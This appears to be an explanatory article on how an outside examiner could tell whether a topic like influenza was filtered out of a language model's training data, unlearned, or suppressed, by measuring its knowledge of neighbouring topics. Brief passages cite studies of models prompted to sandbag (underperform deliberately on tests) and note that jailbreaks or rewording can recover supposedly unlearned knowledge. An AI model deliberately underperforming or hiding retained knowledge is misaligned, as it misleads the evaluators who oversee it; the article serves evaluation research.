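# Telling how a topic was removed from a language model by what the model still knows around it

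## What a model's remaining knowledge can say about a missing topic

A large language model learns almost everything it can state about the world from its training text. Some developers want their models to lack part of that knowledge, usually where a detailed answer could help someone do harm, as with dangerous pathogens. They can leave the subject out of the training text, try to remove it from the finished model, or train the model to withhold it. Any of these methods can produce the same failing score on a test of the subject. But a model that fails on one part of virology will still answer questions about cells, proteins and other viruses, well or badly, and those answers may help show which method the developer used.

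Suppose an outside examiner asks a model 200 four-option multiple-choice questions about influenza viruses, and the model gets 52 right. Guessing would get 50 on average. The developer says that it filtered influenza out of the training data. The examiner cannot see that data or the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned), and can only ask more questions. Influenza is the target topic here, meaning the subject that the model fails on and whose removal the examiner wants to explain.

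### Reading a score at chance

A score of 52 on 200 four-option questions is close to the 50 expected from guessing. The standard deviation of a guesser's score is √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6, so a guesser will usually score between 38 and 62.

A model can also beat chance on a test without knowing the topic. Much of the research on removing hazardous biology uses WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Its 1,273 four-choice questions cover knowledge that is harmless but close enough to hazardous knowledge to serve as a proxy for it. Random guessing would score about 25%, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. A model that knew no virology could reach that score if it had learned from other tests to pick the longest answer. They therefore dropped every question that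 three other language models could get right from the options alone, which left 868.

Researchers usually test knowledge outside the target topic with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and philosophy. A single MMLU average is a poor measure here because it can hide large losses in a few subjects. If a model lost 20 points in both high-school and college biology, and every subject counted equally, its average would fall by only 0.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues instead split the exam into 53 subjects they treated as unrelated knowledge and the two biology subjects, which they treated as related but benign. They left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because these subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio.

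### Three possible histories

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, which uses most of the data, the model reads hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. The loss measures its error and is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and facts get into the weights as a by-product, since a model that has learned some virology predicts virology texts better. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant and determines, among other things, which requests it should decline.

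In data filtering, the developer removes documents flagged by a filter before pretraining the model on the rest. O'Brien and colleagues built a two-step filter that sends any document with two or more words from a list of suspect terms to a small text classifier. The classifier scores the document, and the filter discards it if the score is above a threshold. Pretraining never computes a loss on the discarded text, so that text has no effect on the model's weights. If such a model fails on influenza, it probably never learned the topic, apart from what it picked up from the remaining documents or can infer from its knowledge of general biology.

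Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge. The developer collects a "forget" set of texts on the target topic and, in most methods, a "retain" set of texts on which the model should not change. The crudest method reverses training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison, works on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text. It trains the model until the activations for forget texts point in a direction unrelated to the original one, while keeping the activations for retain texts the same.

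It is unclear how much knowledge unlearning removes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) lists ways other researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge: further training on the topic, further training on something unrelated, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), and even just rewording the question.

Training a model to withhold an answer leaves the knowledge in place by design. The developer shows the model many examples of unwelcome requests paired with refusals, and the model learns to refuse similar requests. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026), the company's deployed assistant refused 98% of the requests in a biosecurity test called BioTIER, while the underlying model scored 88.4% on WMDP-Bio. BioTIER consists of requests for hazardous help, whereas WMDP-Bio covers related but harmless facts,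 but the high WMDP-Bio score still makes it clear that the refusals don't come from ignorance of biology.

An open refusal is easy to recognise, but the examiner with the influenza questions has not seen one. A model whose training led it to answer wrongly or vaguely on the topic is harder to identify, because its answers can look like those of a model that was never trained on the material.

From here on, "suppression" refers to a model's present state, in which the weights still encode the knowledge but it does not appear in the model's answers. Refusal training produces suppression on purpose. Unlearning often produces it by accident, when it blocks access to a fact without removing it. Questioning a model gives testers evidence about its present state, from which they can only infer its history.

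### What developers currently claim

Several developers say that they filter hazardous material, and according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), some have cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights for anyone to download. OpenAI states in the model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025, that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. It is much less specific about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) uses the phrase "filtered for quality and safety" but names no hazardous topic and gives no quantity. In April 2026, Meta credited Muse Spark's refusals on biological and chemical weapons partly to "pretraining data filtering".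 Anthropic's contribution is an experiment, with no claim about any released Claude model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) cut a model's score on hazardous-knowledge questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing, with no significant drop in ordinary chemistry and biology. Other developers may well make similar statements. An outsider can check very little of this. In *Deep Ignorance*, its summary of its work with O'Brien and colleagues, EleutherAI complained in 2025 that no model provider reporting such filtering had described its method, the amount of data removed or the measured effect. Chen and colleagues supply a method and an effect, but for a research model. In Meta's own comparison, Muse Spark scored 88.4% on WMDP-Bio, close to GPT-5.4's 88.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's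 90.1%. That score could mean that Meta's filter removed something much narrower than WMDP-Bio covers, or that it let a good deal through.

### The facts around the gap

So the examiner turns to what surrounds influenza. Related facts come in three kinds, and they stand in different relations to the target topic.

- **Prerequisite facts** are the ones a student needs before the target topic makes sense. A virus cannot build its own proteins and uses the ribosomes of the cell that it infects. Without that, nothing about how influenza multiplies is intelligible.
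- **Adjacent facts** belong to sibling topics at the same level. HIV copies its RNA into DNA. One can know this and know nothing about influenza, or the reverse, though the same textbook chapter may well treat both.
- **General-background facts** belong to the wider field. Mitochondria supply most of a cell's usable energy, which is biology but has no particular link to viruses.

A model's knowledge gradient is how its knowledge of facts changes as they get further from the target topic. (This is unrelated to the gradients used in training.) To interpret the gradient, the examiner needs a reference model, a comparable model that didn't undergo the removal. If the examined model gets 60% on prerequisite questions, for example, the questions may just be hard. The knowledge-delta is the reference model's score minus the examined model's score on the same questions.

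### A sharp gap or a gradual decline

Suppression is commonly expected to leave a sharp gap in a model's knowledge, and filtering a gradual decline. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the reference model scores 80% on influenza and on each of the three kinds of related fact. A model with a sharp gap might score 26% on influenza and 78% to 80% on the related facts. A model with a gradual decline might also score 26% on influenza, but about 60% on prerequisite and adjacent facts and 77% on general background.

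A developer who trains a model to refuse questions about influenza, or to unlearn it, starts with a model that has already learned influenza and the topics around it. The developer chooses examples of what to block and often adds a retain set to protect the rest. The training isn't meant to remove knowledge of ribosomes or HIV, so if the blocking works as intended, only the influenza score should fall, leaving a sharp gap.

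The argument for a gradual decline is that filters of this kind remove whole documents, including what they say about other subjects. A review article on influenza, for example, also explains how antibodies bind to proteins, compares influenza with other respiratory viruses and mentions a dozen pieces of ordinary cell biology. Filtering should therefore greatly weaken the model's knowledge of facts that appear mostly in such articles, but hardly affect its knowledge of facts that every biology textbook repeats, because those remain in thousands of other places in the training data.

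A filter's false positives, the harmless documents it throws out, should strengthen this pattern. Shilov and colleagues put the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* at 44% precision and 98% recall, so 56 of every 100 documents it flags are harmless, and it misses 2 of every 100 it should flag. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately accepted more false positives because they cared more about keeping hazardous documents out than about losing harmless ones. The harmless documents that a biology filter removes will tend to be about biology too, so the model also loses knowledge of topics around the target. False negatives, the hazardous documents that the filter lets through, work against the pattern because they teach the model some of the target topic. Shilov and colleagues worry that this gets worse with scale, because larger models learn more from each example and may need only a few such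 documents.

Both arguments are hypotheses, and each could fail. A sufficiently precise filter could remove articles about influenza and keep those on neighbouring topics. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* fell close to chance on WMDP-Bio with little change on MMLU. Unlearning can also damage knowledge near its target. A forget set made of influenza papers contains a lot of ordinary virology, and a method that damages whatever those papers have in common may damage that too. Tests with RippleBench, a benchmark for the side effects of unlearning, have found losses that fade with distance from the target, much as a filtered model's losses are supposed to.

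Developers also reduce the amount of data on a subject without removing it all. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI both filtered the data for gpt-oss and cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. Such cuts could weaken a model across much of biology, including on facts that no filter flagged. If an examiner found that such a model's knowledge declined gradually around influenza, the shape of the decline alone would not show how much of it the filter caused.

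## Choosing the related questions, measuring their distance and finding a baseline

To detect a decline around influenza, the examiner needs hundreds or thousands of questions on related topics and a measure of how related each topic is. Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025) automated most of this work in *RippleBench*. They built their tool, RippleBench-Maker, for developers who have used unlearning to remove a topic from a model and want to know what else the model lost. An outside examiner can use every step except the last, which compares the model with an earlier version of itself.

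### How RippleBench-Maker builds a test

Rinberg and colleagues started from the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio and worked in five steps.

1. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, names the Wikipedia topic that each question tests. A question about how anthrax toxin forms becomes *Bacillus anthracis*. Many questions share a topic, so this step yields 584 starting topics.
2. A search system finds the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to each starting topic and ranks them. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from each article's text. Articles on similar subjects get similar numbers.
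3. Claude extracts five to ten facts from each article.
4. Claude turns those facts into five multiple-choice questions with four options each, and writes the wrong options as well.
5. The original model and the altered model both answer the questions, and the tool subtracts one score from the other.

The resulting test, RippleBench-Bio, has 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics. A conference abstract by Rinberg and colleagues describes a version with 12,895 topics.

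Two formulas describe the last step. The knowledge-delta on a topic c is

Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c)

where θ is the original model, θ′ is the altered model and U is a measure of performance, in this case the share of correct answers. The ripple effect at distance x is the average knowledge-delta over all topics at that distance from the target:

R(x) = average of Δ(c′) over all topics c′ for which d(c, c′) = x

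Here d is the distance, which Rinberg and colleagues measure by an article's rank in the search results. The ripple curve plots R(x) against x. If the gap is sharp, the curve starts high and falls almost to zero at the first neighbours, while a gradual decline makes the curve slope.

Rinberg and colleagues sort the neighbours of influenza B virus into six bands to explain what the ranks mean. They offer the boundaries as a rough guide and did not measure them.

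| Rank | Relation to influenza B | Example articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Nearly the same topic | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Close, some with possible harmful uses | Avian influenza, Neuraminidase, Viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Adjacent | Rhinovirus, Human metapneumovirus |
| 100–250 | Same part of virology | Virus-like particle, Positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | General biomedicine | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing, *Journal of Virology* |
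| 500 and above | Unrelated | Berkeley DB, Lists of films |

Rinberg and colleagues then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check the steps. Three workers did each task. Topics such as cyclin-dependent kinases are too specialised for most people, so the WMDP-based version of the study kept only questions that Claude rated easy. A second version used school subjects.

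In one task, workers saw a starting topic and two of its neighbours, and chose the more closely related one. In the WMDP-based version, 61.7% of the responses agreed with the search ranking and 14.8% contradicted it. In the rest, workers said the two were equally related or that they didn't know the topic. Agreement was 85% to 97% when one neighbour was in the top ten and the other was far away, but only about half when both were distant. The ranking can therefore be used to compare broad bands, but the difference between rank 300 and rank 600 means very little.

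In another task, workers answered 75.8% of questions correctly when they could see the extracted facts and 47.6% when they could not, and the gap was about the same at every distance. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the questions depend on the facts. But 47.6% is well above the 25% expected from guessing, even though 26.8% of the responses given without the facts were "I don't know". When workers did pick an answer without seeing the facts, they were right about 65% of the time. Some will have known the topic, and others may have spotted the right option from its wording. An examiner should therefore apply the check that O'Brien and colleagues used on WMDP-Bio, and drop every question that other models can answer from the options alone.

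Workers did better on the other two tasks, matching article excerpts to the correct topic 85.2% of the time and questions to their topic 95.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. None of the tasks tested the specialist questions closest to the target, where an examiner most needs good questions.

### What counts as close

Rank is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure how similar two articles are. Wikipedia has hundreds of articles on influenza and related viruses, so the 400th result may still be closely related. Rinberg and colleagues warn that for the Hadza people of Tanzania, the search may already be drifting off the subject by rank 50. An examiner who compares the curves for influenza and a rarer disease at the same rank will therefore be comparing articles at different distances from their topics.

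Directly using the similarity of the embeddings avoids this problem. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. When Rinberg and colleagues plotted their results against cosine similarity, the general pattern stayed the same, but the drop between the target and its first neighbours looked smaller than on the rank scale.

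Either way, the measure picks up shared wording as well as shared subject matter. The closest article to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about an album called *Agent Orange*, and the first seven results include articles on a food dye, the word "orange" and the blood orange. For aerosol science, the search returned articles on vector databases and a web-ranking algorithm. Rinberg and colleagues found such odd matches in fewer than 1% of the cases they reviewed, but an examiner with a single target topic should still read the list of neighbours.

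A knowledge graph gives a more explicit measure of distance. Wikidata, the database behind much of Wikipedia, stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Lionel Messi, plays for, Inter Miami). The distance between two entities is the number of links on the shortest path between them. But every link counts the same, so two people born in London are two links apart, although knowing about one doesn't help you learn about the other.

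Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, used logical consequences instead. They studied edits, in which a developer replaces one fact in a model with another. If an edit moves Messi to a different team, the model should also change the league he plays in, but not his mother's name. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 4,000 edits, each with about 19 to 27 test questions on average. It applies six criteria, which cover:

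- facts that follow from the edit by a logical rule (if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling);
- questions that combine the edited fact with another fact about its new object;
- questions that reach the edited fact through a different subject;
- other names for the same subject;
- other correct answers that should survive, such as a person's existing siblings when the edit adds a new one;
- unrelated facts about the same subject.

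This makes it clear which answers should change, but it takes a lot of manual work. Cohen and colleagues wrote rules for 54 relations and tested only facts within two steps of the edited one. They say it is unclear how to decide automatically which more distant facts an edit should affect.

A more basic difficulty for an examiner is that a removal adds no new fact whose consequences could spread. Questions that combine a removed fact with a surviving one may fail after any kind of removal, so they measure neighbouring knowledge poorly. They also test reasoning, and *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models in earlier tests did worse as the number of logical steps grew.

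Closeness can also be measured inside the model. Training on a fact pushes the weights in a direction called the gradient, and GradSim measures how similar the gradients of two facts are. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examines how GradSim correlates with an edit's effects on related facts. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes other work proposing that facts with similar embeddings are more exposed to harmful side effects. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that side effects come mainly from correlations inside the model, which can differ from the links a person would draw. If so, a search of Wikipedia will miss some of the facts that a removal damages. But computing gradients requires the weights, which the examiner with the influenza questions does not have.

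None of these measures identifies prerequisites. The relation is one-way, since a student needs to know about ribosomes to understand influenza but not the reverse. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions. Ranks can differ by direction, but only because some subjects have more articles than others. Links in a knowledge graph record who discovered a virus or which disease it causes, rather than what a student has to learn first. Logical consequence doesn't identify prerequisites either, since no fact about ribosomes follows from a fact about influenza.

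A band will therefore mix different kinds of fact, and these may have very different removed shares (the fraction of a fact's appearances in the training data that the filter removed). Rinberg and colleagues' closest bands for influenza B contain the virus's relatives, one of its surface enzymes and a disease it can cause. The article on ribosomes would probably rank far behind these, and might not make the first thousand, because most of its text is about protein synthesis.

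A better procedure records each question's distance and type. The search supplies candidate articles and their similarity to the target, and two or more biologists independently label each question as prerequisite, adjacent or general background. They should do this before any model answers the questions, so that the results cannot influence the labels. Rinberg and colleagues' framework allows for these labels because its definition of distance does not require it to be the same in both directions.

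### Repeated questions, a lopsided answer key and uneven difficulty

RippleBench-Bio contains 352,961 different questions but counts each one nearly eight times on average, for a total of about 2.7 million, because each starting topic has its own ranking of articles. An article on viral pneumonia might be 30th for influenza and 600th for ricin, and its questions then count at both distances.

Counting the same question at several distances can make a sharp gap look like a gradual decline. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's score by 20 points on every article within 50 places of any starting topic, and nowhere else. If a quarter of the questions at rank 400 are also within 50 places of another starting topic, the curve will show a 5-point loss at rank 400, though the model has lost nothing on articles distant from every target. Rinberg and colleagues considered counting each question only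 at its smallest distance, but kept the repeats for simplicity. This choice may partly explain why the losses in their published curves fade with distance, but it is unclear how much. An examiner who starts from one topic avoids most of the problem, and one who starts from several should use the smallest distance.

The answer key is also uneven, with A correct in 10.2% of the questions, B in 37.6%, C in 44.1% and D in 8.1%. Other question-writing models show a similar skew. GPT-4o put about 80% of its correct answers at B or C in *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025), and according to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Gemini models favour B and C, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models lean towards B.

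Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the knowledge-delta, because both models answer the same questions. But that holds only if the removal doesn't change how the model guesses. Suppose the reference model scores 70% on a set of questions, and two damaged models know nothing about them. If one always answers C and the other always answers D, the first will score 44%, a loss of 26 points, and the second will score 8%, a loss of 62 points.

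There is some evidence that models do fall back on a few letters. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested small models that were instructed to underperform on questions with up to ten options. Llama-3-8B then gave E or F for 58% of its answers, whereas its honest answers had been spread almost evenly across the letters. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, then rotated the options, and the model's distribution of letters barely changed. These models were told to do badly, though, and an unlearned model may behave differently. In *Leak@k* (2025), a model unlearned with the RMU method could choose "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option on WMDP-Bio. It did so 62.5% of the time and spread its other choices almost evenly over A to D. But the test picked the model's answer by the probability of each option's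 text, so it might not have revealed a preference for a letter.

*Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* describes an easy way to correct for a model's bias towards particular answer letters, which is to ask each question four times with the correct answer in a different position each time. A model that always picks the same letter then scores exactly 25%. The four versions still count as one question when the examiner calculates the score's precision.

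Differences in difficulty are harder to fix. Rinberg and colleagues found that unlearned models did much worse on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on questions about the nearest Wikipedia topics, and took this as a sign that unlearning acts very locally. Some of the gap may come from the questions, because the two sets have different authors and source material. The crowd workers found that the quality of the generated questions did not change with distance, but they did not compare the difficulty of those questions with that of WMDP-Bio's. Rinberg and colleagues themselves criticise earlier tests for taking target and control questions from different sources.

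*SHRED* (2026) compares the WMDP questions with the texts that researchers use for unlearning, and finds that a substantial share of the questions depend on knowledge from outside those texts. A model could therefore lose everything in the texts and still answer some of the questions. For WMDP-Bio, 92.9% of the correct answers share at least one long word with the texts, but many of these matches are coincidences.

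Using generated questions throughout is safer. RippleBench-Bio includes 2,466 of them on the starting topics themselves, and comparing these with questions on the neighbours removes the difference in authorship. The examiner should also measure each loss as a share of the model's original margin over guessing. If guessing scores 25%, a 10-point fall removes half of that margin on hard questions where the model started at 45%, but only a sixth on easy ones where it started at 85%.

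### Finding something to compare with

Computing a knowledge-delta requires two models, but an outside examiner has only one. For an unlearned model, the missing one is the model before unlearning. Rinberg and colleagues had both because Llama 3 8B Instruct is public and other researchers had released unlearned versions of it. A filtered model has no earlier version that knew the topic, so it should be compared with an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues had such a model because they trained it themselves. RippleEdits also needs the earlier model, since it uses only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit.

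The nearest substitute is a sibling model, another model from the same developer. The best sibling is the model's own base version, from before post-training, if the developer has released it. If the base version answers influenza questions well and the assistant does not, filtering cannot explain the failure, because it happens before either version exists. If the base version also fails, the result is less informative, since the developer could have made it unlearn the topic before release. Earlier releases are weaker baselines because they may share the model's filters. OpenAI used the same filters for GPT-4o and gpt-oss, so comparing the two could show no loss on a topic that both models lack.

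Models of similar strength from other developers probably went through different filters, but they also differ in their data, size and post-training. The examiner can correct for part of this by using unrelated subjects as a control. Suppose three comparison models average 78% on chemistry and geology and the examined model gets 72%, so it is 6 points weaker in general. On viruses related to influenza, the three average 76% and the examined model gets 55%, a difference of 21 points. Subtracting the general difference of 6 points leaves 15.

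Whether a 15-point shortfall is unusual depends on how much ordinary models differ from one another. The examiner can measure this by calculating the shortfall for each comparison model as if it were the suspect, and by repeating the calculation for fields that no developer has a reason to filter, such as botany. If shortfalls of 15 points are common, this one is weak evidence of a removal. The correction also assumes that the comparison models still have the topic, because if every developer filters influenza, each model will look normal compared with the others.

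The examiner could also predict the score from how common each fact is. Cohen and colleagues' data show why this might work. They used questions about subjects from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and about random Wikidata subjects, and kept only those the model could answer before the edit. With LLaMA, they kept 87% of the questions about popular subjects and 49% of those about random ones. With GPT-3, they kept 94% and 74%. The examiner could measure this relationship for the examined model on unrelated subjects, using page views or the number of links to an article, and then estimate what the model should score on rhinoviruses.

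This takes no second model, but the predictions will be rough, so the method is more useful for spotting a large loss than for drawing a curve. Page views measure what people look up, which may be only weakly related to how often a fact appears in training data. Developers also include more data on some subjects than others, and a model trained on many medical papers will answer more questions about obscure viruses correctly than page views would predict.

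### Predicting a topic from its neighbours

If a model usually knows about as much of one topic as of the topics around it, the neighbours could serve as the baseline. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models*, tested for this pattern, using the word that sociologists use for the tendency of similar people to be connected. They took facts from five knowledge graphs, one of them biomedical, turned each fact into a sentence and asked five models whether it was true or false. An entity's score K is the share of its facts that the model called true. Its homophily is

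H(v) = 1 − average of |K(v) − K(u)| over all neighbours u of v

If an entity scores 0.7 and its two neighbours score 0.6 and 0.9, the differences are 0.1 and 0.2, and H is 0.85. The formula also appears in *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (2025).

The values of H clustered around 0.8 in each graph, and real neighbours were more alike than the same number of entities picked at random. This supports the basic idea, but the measurement has two problems. All the statements were true, so a model that answered "true" to everything would score 1 on every entity and show perfect homophily. Also, the fact that links two neighbours counts towards both scores, which makes them somewhat alike by construction. Random pairs usually share no fact, so comparing neighbours with them doesn't correct for this.

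Even at face value, an H of 0.8 means that neighbours differ by 20 points on average. Sahu and colleagues also tried to predict which facts a model would not know. The model did not know 54.4% of facts picked at random. This share rose to 57.4% when a predictor picked the facts using only the text of each entity's name or description, and to 61.2% when the predictor also used the graph. So the neighbours help somewhat with prediction, but not enough to give a precise baseline.

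An examiner who uses neighbours this way will also tend to find sharp gaps and miss gradual declines. If filtering has lowered a model's knowledge of rhinoviruses and coronaviruses as well as influenza, the influenza score predicted from them falls too, and the gap looks smaller than it is. Models also know some areas poorly for reasons other than deliberate removal. In one of Sahu and colleagues' examples, countries form a well-known cluster and historical football players and events a less well-known one, but nothing suggests that anyone filtered out football.

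### How many questions it takes

Suppose the reference model would score 70% on a very large set of questions about adjacent viruses, and the examined model 65%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect such a difference. With one answer per question it comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. δ is the size of the difference, here 0.05, and V is the variance of that difference on a single question. If the two models answer separate sets of questions, V is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.4375, and n is about 1,400 questions per model for one band.

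Larger differences take far fewer questions to detect. In the earlier illustration of a gradual decline, the score on prerequisite and adjacent facts fell from 80% to 60%. Detecting that drop would take about 80 questions per model, while detecting the fall from 80% to 77% on general background would take about 2,900. It is therefore much harder to find where the damage ends than to show that nearby knowledge has suffered.

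Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Miller expects some positive correlation even between unrelated models. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the number of questions needed falls from 1,400 to about 690. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that such paired comparisons can sometimes detect differences several times smaller than unpaired comparisons can.

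The examiner needs still more questions when some of them share a topic. A model that never saw an article on rhinoviruses may miss all five questions about it, so the examiner learns less from those five than from five questions on separate topics. Miller found that in tests with groups of related questions, the true standard error (the typical error in a score) was 1.1 to 3 times the value calculated by ignoring the groups. Offsetting a standard error three times as large takes nine times as many questions. With five questions per article and a correlation of 0.2 between answers on the same article, the standard correction multiplies the number of questions by 1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.8, which raises 1,400 to about 2,500. Evaluators often overlook such effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in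 typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

For a narrow target, Wikipedia may not have enough articles. The table shows what RippleBench-Maker would produce around influenza B at five questions per article, and the smallest loss an examiner would have an 80% chance of detecting. It assumes both models answer the same questions, with scores around 70% and a correlation of 0.5, and it ignores the grouping of questions by article.

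| Rank | Articles | Questions | Smallest detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 50 | 19 points |
| 11–50 | 40 | 200 | 9 points |
| 51–100 | 50 | 250 | 8 points |
| 101–250 | 150 | 750 | 5 points |
| 251–500 | 250 | 1,250 | 4 points |

The test is least precise right next to the target, where the difference between a sharp gap and a gradual decline should be clearest. With a correlation of 0.2 within articles, the 40 articles at ranks 11 to 50 can't give more information than 200 independent questions, however many questions the examiner writes on each article. If the developer claims to have removed several pathogens, the examiner can combine results from the same band of ranks around each one.

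Asking each question several times also helps, because a model's answers vary between attempts. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repetition doesn't reduce the chance error that comes from which questions the examiner happened to write. Miller advises against reducing the variation between attempts by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, because this can change the average score and even increase the variance between questions.

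Testing several bands raises the risk of a false alarm. With six independent bands and a 5% risk in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes Holm's standard correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are several comparisons. With six bands, the correction's strictest step raises the number of questions needed per band from 1,400 to about 2,100.

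An examiner who wants to claim a sharp gap has to show that the neighbouring knowledge is intact, and failing to find a loss doesn't show that. If the examined model scores 2 points below the reference on the 200 questions at ranks 11 to 50, the 95% confidence interval under the table's assumptions runs from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 8. That result fits both intact knowledge and a moderate decline. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles a similar problem by setting in advance the largest difference that still counts as no difference. If the examiner sets that limit at 5 points, the whole interval has to lie within 5 points of zero, and 200 questions are too few to make it that narrow.

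## Why removing documents should weaken related knowledge

To interpret a decline in knowledge of topics related to influenza, the examiner needs to know how large a decline filtering should cause. A filter only deletes text, so it can weaken the model's knowledge of rhinoviruses or ribosomes only by removing some of the training text that covers them.

### How a filter weakens facts outside its target

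Filters remove this text partly because they delete some harmless documents by mistake, and partly because the documents they correctly delete also contain other biology (Section 1).

There is some evidence that deleting whole documents also weakens a model's other knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medicine out of their models while preserving biology. One of their filters deleted whole documents, while the other blocked training only on the medical tokens. They varied how strict the filters were, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model each time. Among models with the same loss on medical articles, those trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology articles. So some of the biology that a model loses through document filtering is probably in the same documents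 as medical text. The two filters used different classifiers, though, so part of the difference may come from the classifiers' accuracy.

Learning one subject can also make another easier to learn. A model that has read thousands of influenza papers has learned how virologists use words such as "receptor" and "strain", which helps it learn from papers about coronaviruses. When Shilov and colleagues removed only the biology articles from Wikipedia, their model did as well on medicine, chemistry and the environment as an unfiltered model trained with 7% less computing power. But this effect is hard to isolate, because biology articles also contain medical facts, and the model may have done worse because it never saw those facts.

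### What works against the decline

Documents that the filter misses still teach the model some of the target topic, which makes the gap look shallower. Even small fragments can teach it a surprising amount. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from English training documents that occasionally contained a French phrase.

The other effect that counteracts this weakening appears in subjects far from the removed topic. Developers usually train for a fixed number of tokens, so a model trained without some documents sees more of the others. O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of their pretraining documents and made up the difference by repeating a small part of the rest. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model trained without biology articles improved on culture, geography and history as much as if it had been trained with 10% more compute. A filtered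 model may therefore score slightly higher than its reference model on unrelated subjects.

### Evidence that knowledge follows exposure

These effects matter more if a model's knowledge of a fact depends strongly on how often it has read that fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on general-knowledge questions with the number of relevant training documents. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

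On one of the two question sets, human annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This is only partial evidence that questions about rare facts are not simply harder, because the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them.

In a stronger test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a large collection of web pages, then trained a second model without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It did about the same on questions that had few, because the first model was already bad at those. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse overall, so the missing documents may not explain the whole drop.

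Later work also finds that models recall frequent facts more reliably. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that OLMo, a model with public training data, recalls it correctly. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) gives a likely mechanism. Each time a fact appears in training, the model assigns a somewhat higher probability to the right words, and after enough repetitions the fact starts to appear in its answers. Rare facts remain a problem even as models get larger. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still reports persistent failures on rare and specialised facts.

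It is less clear which documents count as exposure. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) identified facts that OLMo 2 had learned by a certain point in its training. They went back to an earlier saved version, replaced some of the documents that came next, and retrained it over that stretch. When they replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", the model learned fewer of the facts, but its accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 points higher than if it had always given the most common answer. The model stopped learning the facts only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, which was 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents in that stretch. Its knowledge of other facts hardly changed.

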